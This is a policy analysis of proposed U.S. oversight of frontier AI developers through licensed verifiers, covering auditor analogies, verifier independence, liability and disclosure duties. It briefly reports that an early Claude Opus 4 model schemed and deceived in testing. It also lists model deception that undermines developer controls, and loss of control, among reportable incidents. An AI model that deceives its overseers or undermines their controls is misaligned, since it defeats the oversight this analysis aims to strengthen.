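ARI models its supervision of verifiers on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board annually inspects firms with more than 100 such clients and inspects the rest at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and review parts of the work.

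In 39 percent of the audits the board reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46 percent in 2023. The rate for the four largest U.S. firms was lower, at 20 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in 2023. The board tends to pick riskier audits, so these rates probably overstate the problem across all audits. A deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

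AI verifiers are unlikely to do better than auditors at first, since auditors have had generations to agree on what counts as enough evidence. If verifiers matched auditors' rates for 2024, between 10 and 20 of the 50 examinations in phase three would rest on too little evidence, and without inspections the government would not know which ones.

Inspection is also expensive. The PCAOB's budget for 2025 was about $400 million. AI oversight would cost far less because there are so few developers, but it would need inspectors who understood the work. The government would also need to keep its inspection plans secret, because a verifier that knew which six examinations would be repeated could take extra care with those. From 2015 to 2017, people at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board intended to inspect, partly through staff hired from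 the board. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House, would require developers and licensed verifiers to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years and show them to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security on request. Those records would be enough for the Under Secretary to inspect a verifier's work, but the bill does not expressly require such inspections. A verifier's records also cannot replace logs that a developer never made.

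### The verifiers available now

The best-known outside testers of frontier models, METR and Apollo Research, each had no more than a few dozen staff in 2025. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how well models can complete long tasks by themselves, including AI research. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive the people who use them.

Small groups can still find serious problems. In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version. But access depends on what developers agree to. When METR tested GPT-5 that year, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. ARI's accredited verifiers could not work under such terms, so even an experienced tester has little practice yet in the job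 ARI describes.

Some other risk domains have specialists too. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology, and Irregular, which raised $80 million in 2025, tests their cyber abilities. Harmful manipulation has no comparably established specialist, so it would probably be among the last domains to leave phase one.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is trying to create the field. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched it in January 2026. It had raised $7.5 million toward a $13 million target, which would pay for 14 staff for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. That comes to about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, the 200 private testers that phase three might need would cost about $93 million a year.

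AVERI does not plan to supply the auditors. *The Launch of AVERI*, by Brundage, describes the institute as "not trying to be the auditors exactly", although it runs pilot projects. The audits AVERI has in mind would go well beyond testing models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors get deep access to private information and examine internal deployment, information security and how a company makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings.

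In August 2026, AVERI published the results of a pilot that dealt with one practical obstacle. A developer doesn't want outsiders to copy its model, and a tester doesn't want the developer to see the questions, since the company could then train the model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI and Google got around this with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model:

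1. Both sides approved the code that would run the test, and the hardware confirmed that this was the code in use.
2. The encrypted questions and the model entered a sealed computing environment at Google.
3. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

The method could also help federal examiners repeat a verifier's test without revealing the questions. But the pilot was limited to unreleased questions from a standard safety test, run on a model well behind the frontier, and it did not examine how Google makes decisions.

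Khan concludes that a pool of qualified auditors "does not meaningfully exist today", and the evidence from 2026 supports that. Several domains have capable testers, but no organization is known to have done the full examination that either ARI's plan or the FRONTIER Act would require.

### Waiting for a market or creating one

Under ARI's plan, the market for verifiers opens only after an official certifies that firms have the necessary staff, so a firm has little reason to hire 40 biologists beforehand. The Decoder reports that business customers and insurers could push developers toward audits without a mandate, but a company buying software will rarely pay for an examination of biological weapons risk. The government could also pay promising firms to work beside federal examiners during phase one, which would let both sides learn before anyone depended on the results. OpenAI's proposal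 would allow federal grants to assessment organizations. Khan thinks some such support is probably necessary, but warns that whoever awards the grants will influence which methods and assessors survive.

The FRONTIER Act would create demand by law, because every very large developer would have one year to hire a verifier once the first suitable license was issued. Verification firms would know that customers were coming, which is an advantage over ARI's plan. But if five developers needed a verifier and the licensed firms could take only two clients in total, the other three developers would break the law through no fault of their own. The Under Secretary would then be under pressure to license weaker firms.

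Congress could learn of this early from the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) annual market report, since it would also cover verifiers' independence and any barriers to new verifiers. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the first report would be due a year later. If the first license were issued in February 2028, Congress would then have about 11 months to act on a bad report before the hiring deadline. The report would not postpone that deadline, and 11 months is not long for Congress to amend a law.

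ARI would review the shift to verifiers only in the later years of its nine-year plan, and would do better to copy the annual report. The GAO could check the evidence before a domain moved to phase two and again before it moved to phase three. That would make it harder for a Secretary to certify a weak verifier market to save money, or to refuse to certify a strong one to protect the agency's staff.

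The FRONTIER Act would benefit from a similar test, with developers' duty to hire a verifier starting only when licensed verifiers could serve every developer that needed one. But someone would have to examine developers in the meantime, and the bill does not provide for federal examiners. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the office will be "unprepared" and "underpowered" even for the duties already in the bill.

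## Keeping verifiers independent: selection, payment and liability

Even a large pool of skilled verifiers would be of little use if developers could choose the most lenient one. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical AI company, pays a verifier $2 million to examine one model for biological risk, and a bad report would cost Alder $50 million by delaying the release. Alder can discourage bad reports without offering a bribe. If it hires a different verifier after receiving one, other verifiers will see that bad reports lose them business.

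The verifier can be lenient without lying. It can use the weaker of two attack methods or accept Alder's explanation of a strange result, and each choice will look defensible on its own. This leniency would be hard to detect because testing a frontier model still depends heavily on judgment.

### Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest. A bank that bundled home loans into a security paid an agency to rate it, and investors relied on the rating. *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011) reported fees of up to $135,000 for rating a mortgage-backed security and up to $750,000 for a more complicated product built from such securities. An agency that gave low ratings could lose that income. Internal emails showed that employees knew some ratings would not hold, and that the agencies put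 off tougher criteria "to preserve market share". The agencies later cut to junk more than 90 percent of the AAA ratings they had given to mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, blamed the failure of credit ratings on pressure from the firms that paid for them, but also on flawed computer models, a lack of resources and weak public oversight. Moody's gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006, more than 30 every working day, according to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. AI verifiers will have far fewer products to examine, but their methods may be just as flawed, and making verifiers independent would not fix those methods.

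Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reform law in 2010, but Insurance Journal (2011) reported the following April that the law had done little about credit raters' basic conflict of interest. Changing who pays is probably easier before an industry exists to oppose the change, which is a good reason to decide now who will pay AI verifiers.

### ARI's safeguards and their gaps

Under one of the five main safeguards ARI proposes for its private verifiers, developers would pay their examination fees into a fund run by the regulator. The regulator would pay the verifiers from that fund, so Alder could not withhold money from a verifier whose report it disliked. But ARI does not specify who sets the fee. If Alder negotiated the price with its chosen verifier and the fund only passed on the money, Alder could still offer $3 million to a firm known for being lenient. A fixed fee schedule would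 prevent that.

ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from any one developer, so that losing a client would not ruin the firm. It gives no figure, saying only that the cap should suit the size of the market.

Verifiers and government examination teams would also have to rotate. A verifier that must leave Alder in three years has less to gain by pleasing it, and the next verifier may find what the first one missed. But the new verifier would first have to learn how Alder works, and a lenient verifier could still attract other developers. Restrictions on changing jobs would address individual conflicts of interest, since a tester who hopes to work at Alder next year may hesitate to embarrass it. The restrictions would cover both private verifiers and government examiners, but ARI does not say how long anyone would have to wait.

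The strongest safeguard comes in the last of ARI's three phases, when the government assigns one of each developer's two verifiers. Alder could not replace that verifier, and an unduly favorable report from the verifier it chose would stand out beside the other report.

### Conflict rules in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act leaves most of these questions to regulation. Under the text before the U.S. House, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules on conflicts of interest. Verifiers would have to report their funding sources and how they earn revenue, and check their staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry. The bill does not require a payment fund, a revenue cap, rotation or a waiting period before changing jobs, although the Under Secretary could probably add some of them.

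The bill bans financial ties and pay that depends on results for the unlicensed auditors who check compliance, but not for the licensed verifiers who judge adequacy, even though the verifiers' work involves more judgment and so leaves more room for leniency. The Under Secretary would presumably set similar rules for verifiers, but Congress could do so itself by adding two sentences to the bill.

The reporting rule would catch common ownership of verifiers and developers, which ARI's list misses. Suppose an investment fund is a verifier's largest owner, with 30 percent, and also owns 10 percent of Alder. The verifier could satisfy any revenue cap, because the fund's investment isn't revenue from Alder, but the fund would lose money if Alder's release were delayed. A report on funding sources would reveal the connection. The Under Secretary would then need a rule on how much common ownership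 to allow.

An applicant for a license must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. The regulations will have to define what this means for a firm that depends on fees from AI developers. Excluding every such firm would leave no verifiers, but the test still has to account for fees because they are the most obvious conflict of interest.

The July text is weaker on selection than the final phase of ARI's plan. Each very large developer would hire its own verifier, and the bill does not provide for the government to assign one.

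### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested several of these safeguards together in a real market for inspections, working with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire auditors to measure their air and water pollution. Auditors visited each plant three times a year and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

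The rules already contained two safeguards that also appear in the AI proposals. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke its certification for inaccurate reports. Neither prevented widespread cheating. According to auditors and plants, a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), about half what it cost to collect and analyze the samples, so some auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

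The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to the audit requirement. The researchers placed 233 of them in a treatment group at random and left 240 under the old rules. They made four changes for the treatment group:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year. This was enough to cover a proper audit. Plants in the control group reported paying about 24,000 on average.
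3. They had engineering colleges repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. These colleges could not audit such plants themselves, so they were not competing with the auditors.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

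Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges check a sample of plants in the control group. Auditors had reported only 7 percent of these plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59 percent above it. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would satisfy the law without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

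The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants in the treatment group. Changing the incentives therefore improved reporting without having to find more honest auditors.

Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, but the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

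The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains this result, since plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to a severe penalty. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

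Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They cannot say which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomize it separately. The changes also probably depend on one another. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing figures.

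### How much would carry over to AI

The two AI plans would adopt different parts of the Gujarat package.

| | Gujarat experiment | ARI blueprint, phase three | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner? | The researchers, at random | The developer chooses one and the government the other | The developer |
| How does the examiner get paid? | A fixed fee from a central pool | From a regulator-run fund; ARI does not specify who sets the fee | Not specified; presumably by the developer |
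| Does anyone repeat the work? | Yes, 20 percent of readings | Federal examiners audit and inspect it, but ARI gives no rate | Only if the Under Secretary orders it |
| Does accuracy affect pay? | Yes, in the second year | No | No |

The experiment is good evidence that selection, payment and checking can change what examiners report. It doesn't show how large the change would be for AI. A college could return to the same smokestack and measure the same gas by the same method, but two competent teams that attack an AI model may get different results because one has thought of a better attack. If the regulator paid verifiers by how closely they matched its own results, they would have a reason to copy its methods, including its mistakes.

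Repeating a test is easier with AI in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the verifier tested, whereas a smokestack's emissions change from day to day. An examiner could rerun the reported tests on that copy to check whether the verifier ran them and recorded the results correctly. These back-checks could begin at once, but tying verifiers' pay to accuracy should wait until examiners agree on what a good test is.

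The small number of examinations would also limit what back-checks could show. If five developers each needed two private examinations in each of ARI's five risk domains, back-checking 20 percent would mean repeating 10 of 50 examinations per cycle. A verifier that did ten examinations could expect two repeats, which might deter it from inventing results but would be too few to rank it reliably against its competitors.

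Random assignment would also be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year and 34 in the second, and each plant visit took about a day. A new AI verifier might need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where learning about a client is costly, which would suit AI.

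They also point out that reputation can be a stronger incentive in a market with only a few examiners, since each has more to lose from exposure, but that it has not reliably kept quality high in the United States, even in very concentrated markets. For example, the reputations of the three main credit rating agencies did not protect investors.

### A revenue cap with only five developers

Dependence on a client seems to matter. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

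ARI's cap is meant to limit this kind of dependence, but it could leave very few verifiers. Suppose the cap is 25 percent, all developers pay equal fees, and verifiers have no other income. Each verifier then needs at least four clients, because with three it would get a third of its revenue from each. If five developers each need two verifiers in one domain, there are ten contracts, which is enough for two verifiers but not for three, who would need twelve.

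| Cap on revenue from one developer | Clients each verifier needs | Most verifiers if five developers need one each | Most verifiers if five developers need two each | Most verifiers if ten developers need two each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| One third | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 25 percent | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 20 percent | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 percent | 10 | None | None | 2 |

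With only two verifiers, every developer has to use both. Whichever verifier Alder chose, the government would have to assign the other. Rotation would only swap which of them counted as Alder's choice. If one firm lost its accreditation, no replacement would have experience in the domain.

The problem is worse when each developer needs only one verifier, as in ARI's second phase. A 25 percent cap would then limit each verifier to one developer, just when ARI hopes a market will form. The same would happen under the FRONTIER Act if five developers needed a verifier and the Under Secretary adopted such a cap. Fitting the cap to the market's size, as ARI promises, would require a loose cap at first, perhaps 50 percent, and a tighter one as more developers came under the law.

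Unequal fees make the cap harder to meet. If Alder paid $4 million for an examination because its models were more complicated, and the other four developers paid $2 million each, a verifier that served all five would get a third of its income from Alder. Under a 25 percent cap, no specialist in that domain could examine Alder without outside income.

Working in several domains would make a verifier less dependent on any one developer, as long as the work came from different developers. A verifier that examined Alder in all five domains would have more revenue, but all of it would still come from Alder. Suppose five firms had experts in every domain and each did two examinations per domain. They could divide the 50 examinations so that each firm examined every developer twice, and no developer would supply more than 20 percent of any firm's revenue. Every domain would then have five competing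 verifiers, although today's specialists in biology or cyber capability would have to expand or merge to cover all five domains.

Outside income would also allow more verifiers. At $2 million per examination, a firm with three clients would need $2 million in outside income to meet the 25 percent cap, and a firm with two would need $4 million. If every firm had two clients and that much outside income, the ten contracts in a domain could support five verifiers.

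Testing AI products for hospitals would make a verifier less dependent on Alder, but selling Alder advice on how to pass its examination would do the opposite. The cap should therefore count every payment from Alder and its affiliates. Congress could also ban such consulting, much as it has restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

A firm that supplies less than 25 percent of an examiner's funding can still affect the examiner's behavior. Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in U.S. history, supplied 15 percent of the budget of its federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the office's director treated the bank as a "constituent". Examiners recorded nearly 500 serious deficiencies in five years, yet the office did not consider enforcement action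 until the bank began losing large sums in 2008.

If five developers shared the cost of federal AI examiners equally, each would supply 20 percent of the funding. The danger of relying on that money would be smaller than in banking if the developers could not choose another regulator. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission noted that financial firms could pick their preferred regulators, which led to a race to the weakest one. An AI developer that had to pay a fixed fee to a single regulator could not threaten to switch to another.

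By the same reasoning, the regulator could apply a strict cap to contracts that developers award to private verifiers and a looser one to work that the government assigns them. If Alder can't dismiss a verifier or change its fee, the share of the verifier's income that comes from Alder matters less. The market could then support more firms, and developers would gain little extra influence.

### When someone could sue a verifier

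The threat of a lawsuit might also make a verifier careful, but the FRONTIER Act would remove most of that threat. A verifier that held a license when it assessed a model would be immune, under federal and state law, from claims over losses caused by a catastrophe involving that model.

The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury that resulted from the verifier's willful misconduct. The bill uses the definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The plaintiff would have to show that the verifier intended to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

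Suppose Alder's verifier approves a model that then contributes to a catastrophe.

| What the verifier did | If people died or suffered serious injury | If only property was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tested the wrong version by mistake | Immune | Immune |
| Copied old test figures to save time | Liable only if a court finds willful misconduct | Immune |
| Lied about a known danger to keep Alder's business | Probably liable, if the proof is strong enough | Immune |

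The last cell is hard to defend. A cyberattack could destroy $5 billion of property, and the victims could not sue the verifier even if it had deliberately lied. The government could still revoke the verifier's license and might be able to prosecute it for making false statements to a federal agency, but neither step would compensate the victims.

Two other rules would make it harder to prove willful misconduct. A verifier that followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations could not be guilty of it. If the verifier asked the court to dismiss the case, the plaintiff could not demand its internal documents until the court had ruled. Those documents often contain the evidence of intent, so some good cases would probably fail before the plaintiff could see it.

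The immunity is also one-sided, because it covers losses from a catastrophe but not a developer's complaint that a verifier was too harsh. If the verifier wrongly failed Alder's model and Alder lost $50 million in sales, nothing in the immunity section would stop Alder from suing. Their contract might limit such claims, but Alder would help write it. A nervous verifier could conclude that a lenient mistake was legally safer than a strict one. Congress should at least protect verifiers from lawsuits over adverse findings made in good faith.

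### Starting a market and keeping it careful

The case for immunity is that few firms would enter the market without it. A verifier that did ten examinations a year at $2 million each would earn $20 million. Under the bill, property damage counts as catastrophic only above $1 billion, fifty times the firm's yearly revenue. If a court held the verifier liable for 5 percent of a $1 billion loss, it would owe $50 million. Insurers would have little experience on which to base a price and might refuse to cover the firm. The firms most willing to take the risk might be those with few assets to lose.

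Supporters can also point out that a verifier could still lose its license for bad work. Fathom wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", and under the July text that accountability would come mainly from the threat of losing their license. Gujarat's auditors faced a similar threat, but it had little effect while nobody was checking their readings.

ARI argues that nothing could be worse for frontier AI safety than a robust verifier market with "immunity from its own negligent conduct". It would consider relaxing a verifier's liability only while the government examines developers in the same domain. During that period, federal examiners would be responsible for public safety, and the limited protection might help new verifiers get started. The protection would shrink as verifiers took over most of the compliance work.

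This is more sensible than permanent immunity, but it could leave victims with only the developer to sue. Federal law generally bars suits over officials' discretionary judgments, so if government examiners and a protected verifier both missed a danger, the victims might be unable to recover anything from either.

ARI's plan also needs to specify which date determines a verifier's liability protection, since that protection might shrink after the verifier examines a model but before harm occurs. The FRONTIER Act is clearer on this point because immunity depends on whether the verifier had a license at the time of the assessment. ARI could similarly apply the rules in force on the day of the examination. Otherwise, a verifier could become liable years later for work it had priced assuming it was protected.

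Neither side should expect too much from liability, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose an extra week of testing costs a verifier $200,000, and skipping it raises the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. If the verifier would owe $100 million after a catastrophe, skipping the week adds only $100,000 to its expected costs, so a firm that cared only about money would skip it. Full responsibility for a $1 billion loss would raise that expected cost to $1 million, but a firm with $20 million in revenue could not pay $1 billion.

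Back-checks would do more in this example. Suppose the regulator repeats one examination in five, can tell when a verifier has skipped the work, and then takes away a $2 million contract. Skipping the work carries an expected loss of $400,000, so the verifier is better off doing the extra week of testing. Real examiners would miss some shortcuts, but they would catch others long before anyone was hurt.

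Liability would still be worth keeping because it gives victims some compensation and because a lawsuit can reveal how an examination failed. Congress could make verifiers liable for negligence up to a fixed amount, such as $50 million, and require insurance to cover it. The limit would let firms estimate their costs, and insurers would have their own reason to ask whether a verifier's methods were sound. If no insurer would offer such a policy at first, the government could provide it for a few years.

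### What a favorable report would do for the developer

Under ARI's plan, no examination result would give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability. A safe harbor would protect Alder from certain claims if it had passed its examination. A presumption would make a court assume that Alder had acted properly unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Alder could still show a favorable report to a jury as evidence that it had taken care, and the jury could decide how much weight to give it.

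The FRONTIER Act's immunity section likewise covers verifiers but not developers. Protecting developers too would put more pressure on verifiers. In the example above, a favorable report that lets Alder release a model a month earlier is worth $50 million. If it also protected Alder from a $5 billion lawsuit, Alder would have far more reason to look for a verifier willing to write it.

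## Transparency duties: what developers disclose, to whom and when

An independent verifier sees a developer's work only during an examination. Between examinations, officials depend on what the developer tells them, and everyone else depends on what it publishes. ARI's proposal and the FRONTIER Act would both require developers to report regularly. ARI mainly wants reports on how far AI has taken over the developers' own research, while the bill would require reports on dangerous models and incidents.

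### Three audiences

An outside scientist who doubts Alder's virology quiz needs to know what was on the quiz and how the model did. An official deciding whether to send examiners needs recent figures, including some that Alder would not want competitors to see. A verifier needs the original logs, because a summary can leave out the fault the verifier is looking for.

| Audience | ARI blueprint | FRONTIER Act, July text |
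|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety frameworks; test results when a public model comes out; regular risk reports; a summary of one part of the filings on automated research; a yearly report of combined figures | Large developers' frameworks; a report on each new or substantially changed model; redacted reports by auditors and verifiers |
| Regulator | Quarterly filings on automated research; a filing within four business days of a material change; prompt incident reports | Incident reports within 72 hours; large developers' quarterly summaries of risk from internal use; full copies of redacted publications; verifiers' reports |
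| Verifier | Internal records, when the regulator sends it to look into a filing | The unredacted records, staff and systems it needs for its assessment |

ARI does not specify what a verifier could see in an ordinary examination. A statute should settle that, since a verifier cannot check compliance from the developer's published framework alone.

### Why ARI singles out automated research

ARI would require special filings only on the automation of AI research, because advances there could speed up the dangers in every other risk domain and outpace the regulator's standards. ARI also expects human oversight to shrink as automation grows, which would make it harder to start collecting good information later.

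Researchers still disagree about whether automation will lead to runaway progress or a stall. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, reviewed the evidence in August 2026 and found it mixed. Anthropic's tests suggested that progress sped up with its Mythos models, but the research group Epoch AI found no recent speedup in its independent tests. The companies hold much of the evidence that could settle the question, and ARI wants the government to have access to it.

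### What a quarterly filing would contain

Each filing would center on measures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power a developer devotes to autonomous work. The examiner could compare the reported share with the computers' job logs. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI systems had replaced, but only as a supplement.

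Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They consider the distribution of computing power a promising one to report confidentially to governments, but note that companies would first need systems to classify the purpose of each computing job. Someone would also have to define "autonomous". Otherwise, a company could call work supervised when an employee just clicks "continue" once an hour while an AI system runs experiments.

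The filing would also give the share of AI outputs that a person examined, and report on whether the oversight was meaningful. ARI's test includes whether:

- people can and do step in before an output becomes part of wider research
- the volume and speed of the outputs still let a supervisor assess each action properly
- the supervisor has the information and resources to verify that the system is safe
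- the review rules give people real control over the system's decisions

The condition on volume and speed is there because review can get much worse even if the share of outputs reviewed stays the same. Suppose Alder's AI systems produce 10,000 outputs a week and its staff review 2,000 of them for 15 minutes each, which takes 500 hours. If output grows to 40,000 a week and Alder hires nobody, the staff can still review 20 percent, but in less than four minutes each.

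Under ARI's proposal, Congress would write "four disclosure categories" into the statute, but the blueprint names only one: safety, evaluation and oversight. The other three do not appear to be public. The omission matters because developers would report the share of their computing that goes to each category, and a broad category could hide a change that a narrow one would reveal.

Congress could start from the Epoch AI scheme used in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The scheme divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were doing more of every kind of work in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning was still a very small part of their output. A jump in the "deciding" category would therefore be an important warning, and an official would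 miss it if the law combined deciding with writing code.

### The securities forms that ARI copied

ARI would adapt two corporate disclosure forms, the 10-Q and the 8-K, to AI research. Publicly traded U.S. companies file a 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of their financial year, with financial statements and updates on their main risks. If something important happens between those reports, such as a bankruptcy or the departure of a chief executive, they file an 8-K, usually within four business days.

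The securities forms themselves would not be enough. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose adding AI incidents to Form 8-K, but companies would have to disclose only what matters to their investors. An unreleased model that could design a pathogen might not affect this year's profits, so it could go unreported. They also note that changes to the law in 2012 let large private firms avoid public reporting, whereas ARI would receive filings from every covered developer, publicly traded or not.

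The biggest difference is that anyone can read a 10-Q. Analysts compare it with competitors' filings, investors who bet against the company look for errors, and shareholders can sue over false statements. ARI's filings would be confidential, so officials would have to do nearly all of this checking themselves, and they could not do it well without examiners and access to the underlying records.

In May 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed letting public companies report every six months instead of quarterly (*SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). Six months may be often enough for a company whose business changes slowly, but it would be too long between reports on AI research.

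### A material change at Alder

ARI does not define a material change. Suppose the regulations define it as a rise of at least 10 percentage points in the share of research computing devoted to autonomous work. Alder reports that in the first quarter of 2028, autonomous work used 30 percent of its research computing and humans reviewed 25 percent of outputs. On April 20, it lets a new internal model choose and run experiments.

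| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Thursday, May 4 | A monthly check shows that the autonomous share has reached 55 percent and that staff now review only 8 percent of outputs. |
| Wednesday, May 10 | The filing is due. Alder reports both figures and the response that its safety framework requires: a senior researcher must now approve every large experiment. |
| May 15 | Officials see that Alder has not added reviewers. They open a for-cause examination and hire an accredited verifier to carry it out under their direction. |
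| May 22 to June 9 | The verifier works from Alder's internal records. It takes a random sample of 400 outputs marked as reviewed and finds that staff approved 120 of them in under ten seconds. |
| June 14 | The verifier reports that staff properly reviewed at most about 5.6 percent of all outputs, not 8 percent. |
| June 21 | The regulator requires Alder to file every month and has federal examiners decide whether it broke its safety framework. |

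If no verifier was accredited for automated research by then, federal examiners would do the work themselves. Either way, the findings could also inform the next round of standards.

Alder filed on time if the four days run from discovery, as they do in the main text of the blueprint. ARI's summary table counts from the change, which would have made the filing due on April 26, before anyone at Alder knew about the problem. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it gives companies a reason to check less often. The regulations could prevent that by requiring weekly measurements.

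The blueprint also describes what these filings contain in terms of "gains" in automation. If Alder had dismissed half its reviewers and changed nothing else, it might not have had to file until the end of the quarter. A sharp fall in human review should also trigger a filing.

ARI would never penalize a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and it would protect one that corrected its own errors in good faith. The regulator therefore could not fine Alder just for admitting that its staff reviewed 8 percent of outputs. But if Alder had promised in its framework to review 20 percent, its lawyers might argue that a penalty for breaking the promise was really a penalty for reporting the breach. The statute should make clear that a developer can still be penalized for misconduct that it truthfully discloses.

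### How ARI's measures compare with OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published figures on its own automation, though no law required it to. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the humans' total working time. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

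This supports ARI's choice of frequent filings. The ratio went from below 1 to above 3 in less than three months, and a company reporting twice a year could have filed in June and not disclosed the change until December.

The figures do not show that AI was doing three quarters of the research, because an agent can run for hours and accomplish little. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI warns that measures such as lines of code are easy to count but hard to interpret, and that its data cover most but not all of its agent use.

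OpenAI's main figures also leave out the two measures ARI stresses most, the share of computing used for autonomous work and the share of outputs that people review. If a competitor chose different figures, nobody could compare the two companies. The uniform measures ARI insists on would solve this problem.

OpenAI's experience in August also shows why filings should cover the whole company. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then unreleased, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analyzed, the computing power allocated to models in Astra's class fell by 59.2 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. An official who saw only the drop for Astra's class would have concluded that research had slowed sharply, when most of it had moved to other models.

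### What developers would report under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's broadest disclosure duty is a public report on each new or substantially changed model, which the developer must publish no later than the day it makes the model available to others. Under the text before the U.S. House, the report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. It must also cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. The Act has no special program for automated research.

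A developer could delay the public report if it released the model under confidentiality rules for security reasons, as long as it sent the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by the time of release. The bill would also forbid developers from knowingly giving a false impression in a model report, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. The summary would be due every three months unless the two agreed on another reasonable schedule. Birch, the hypothetical laboratory with almost no revenue, would not have to send one, even though only its own staff use its model. ARI's plan would require Birch to file like everyone else.

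California law already requires similar summaries. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that a developer there has to summarize only the assessments it chooses to make, so it can tell officials less by investigating less. The federal bill has much the same problem, although the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for safety frameworks could reduce it by specifying what a developer must assess.

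Every frontier developer, including Birch, would have to report critical safety incidents. These are:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or other unauthorized access to them
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model
- deception by a model, outside a test designed to provoke it, that undermines its developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk

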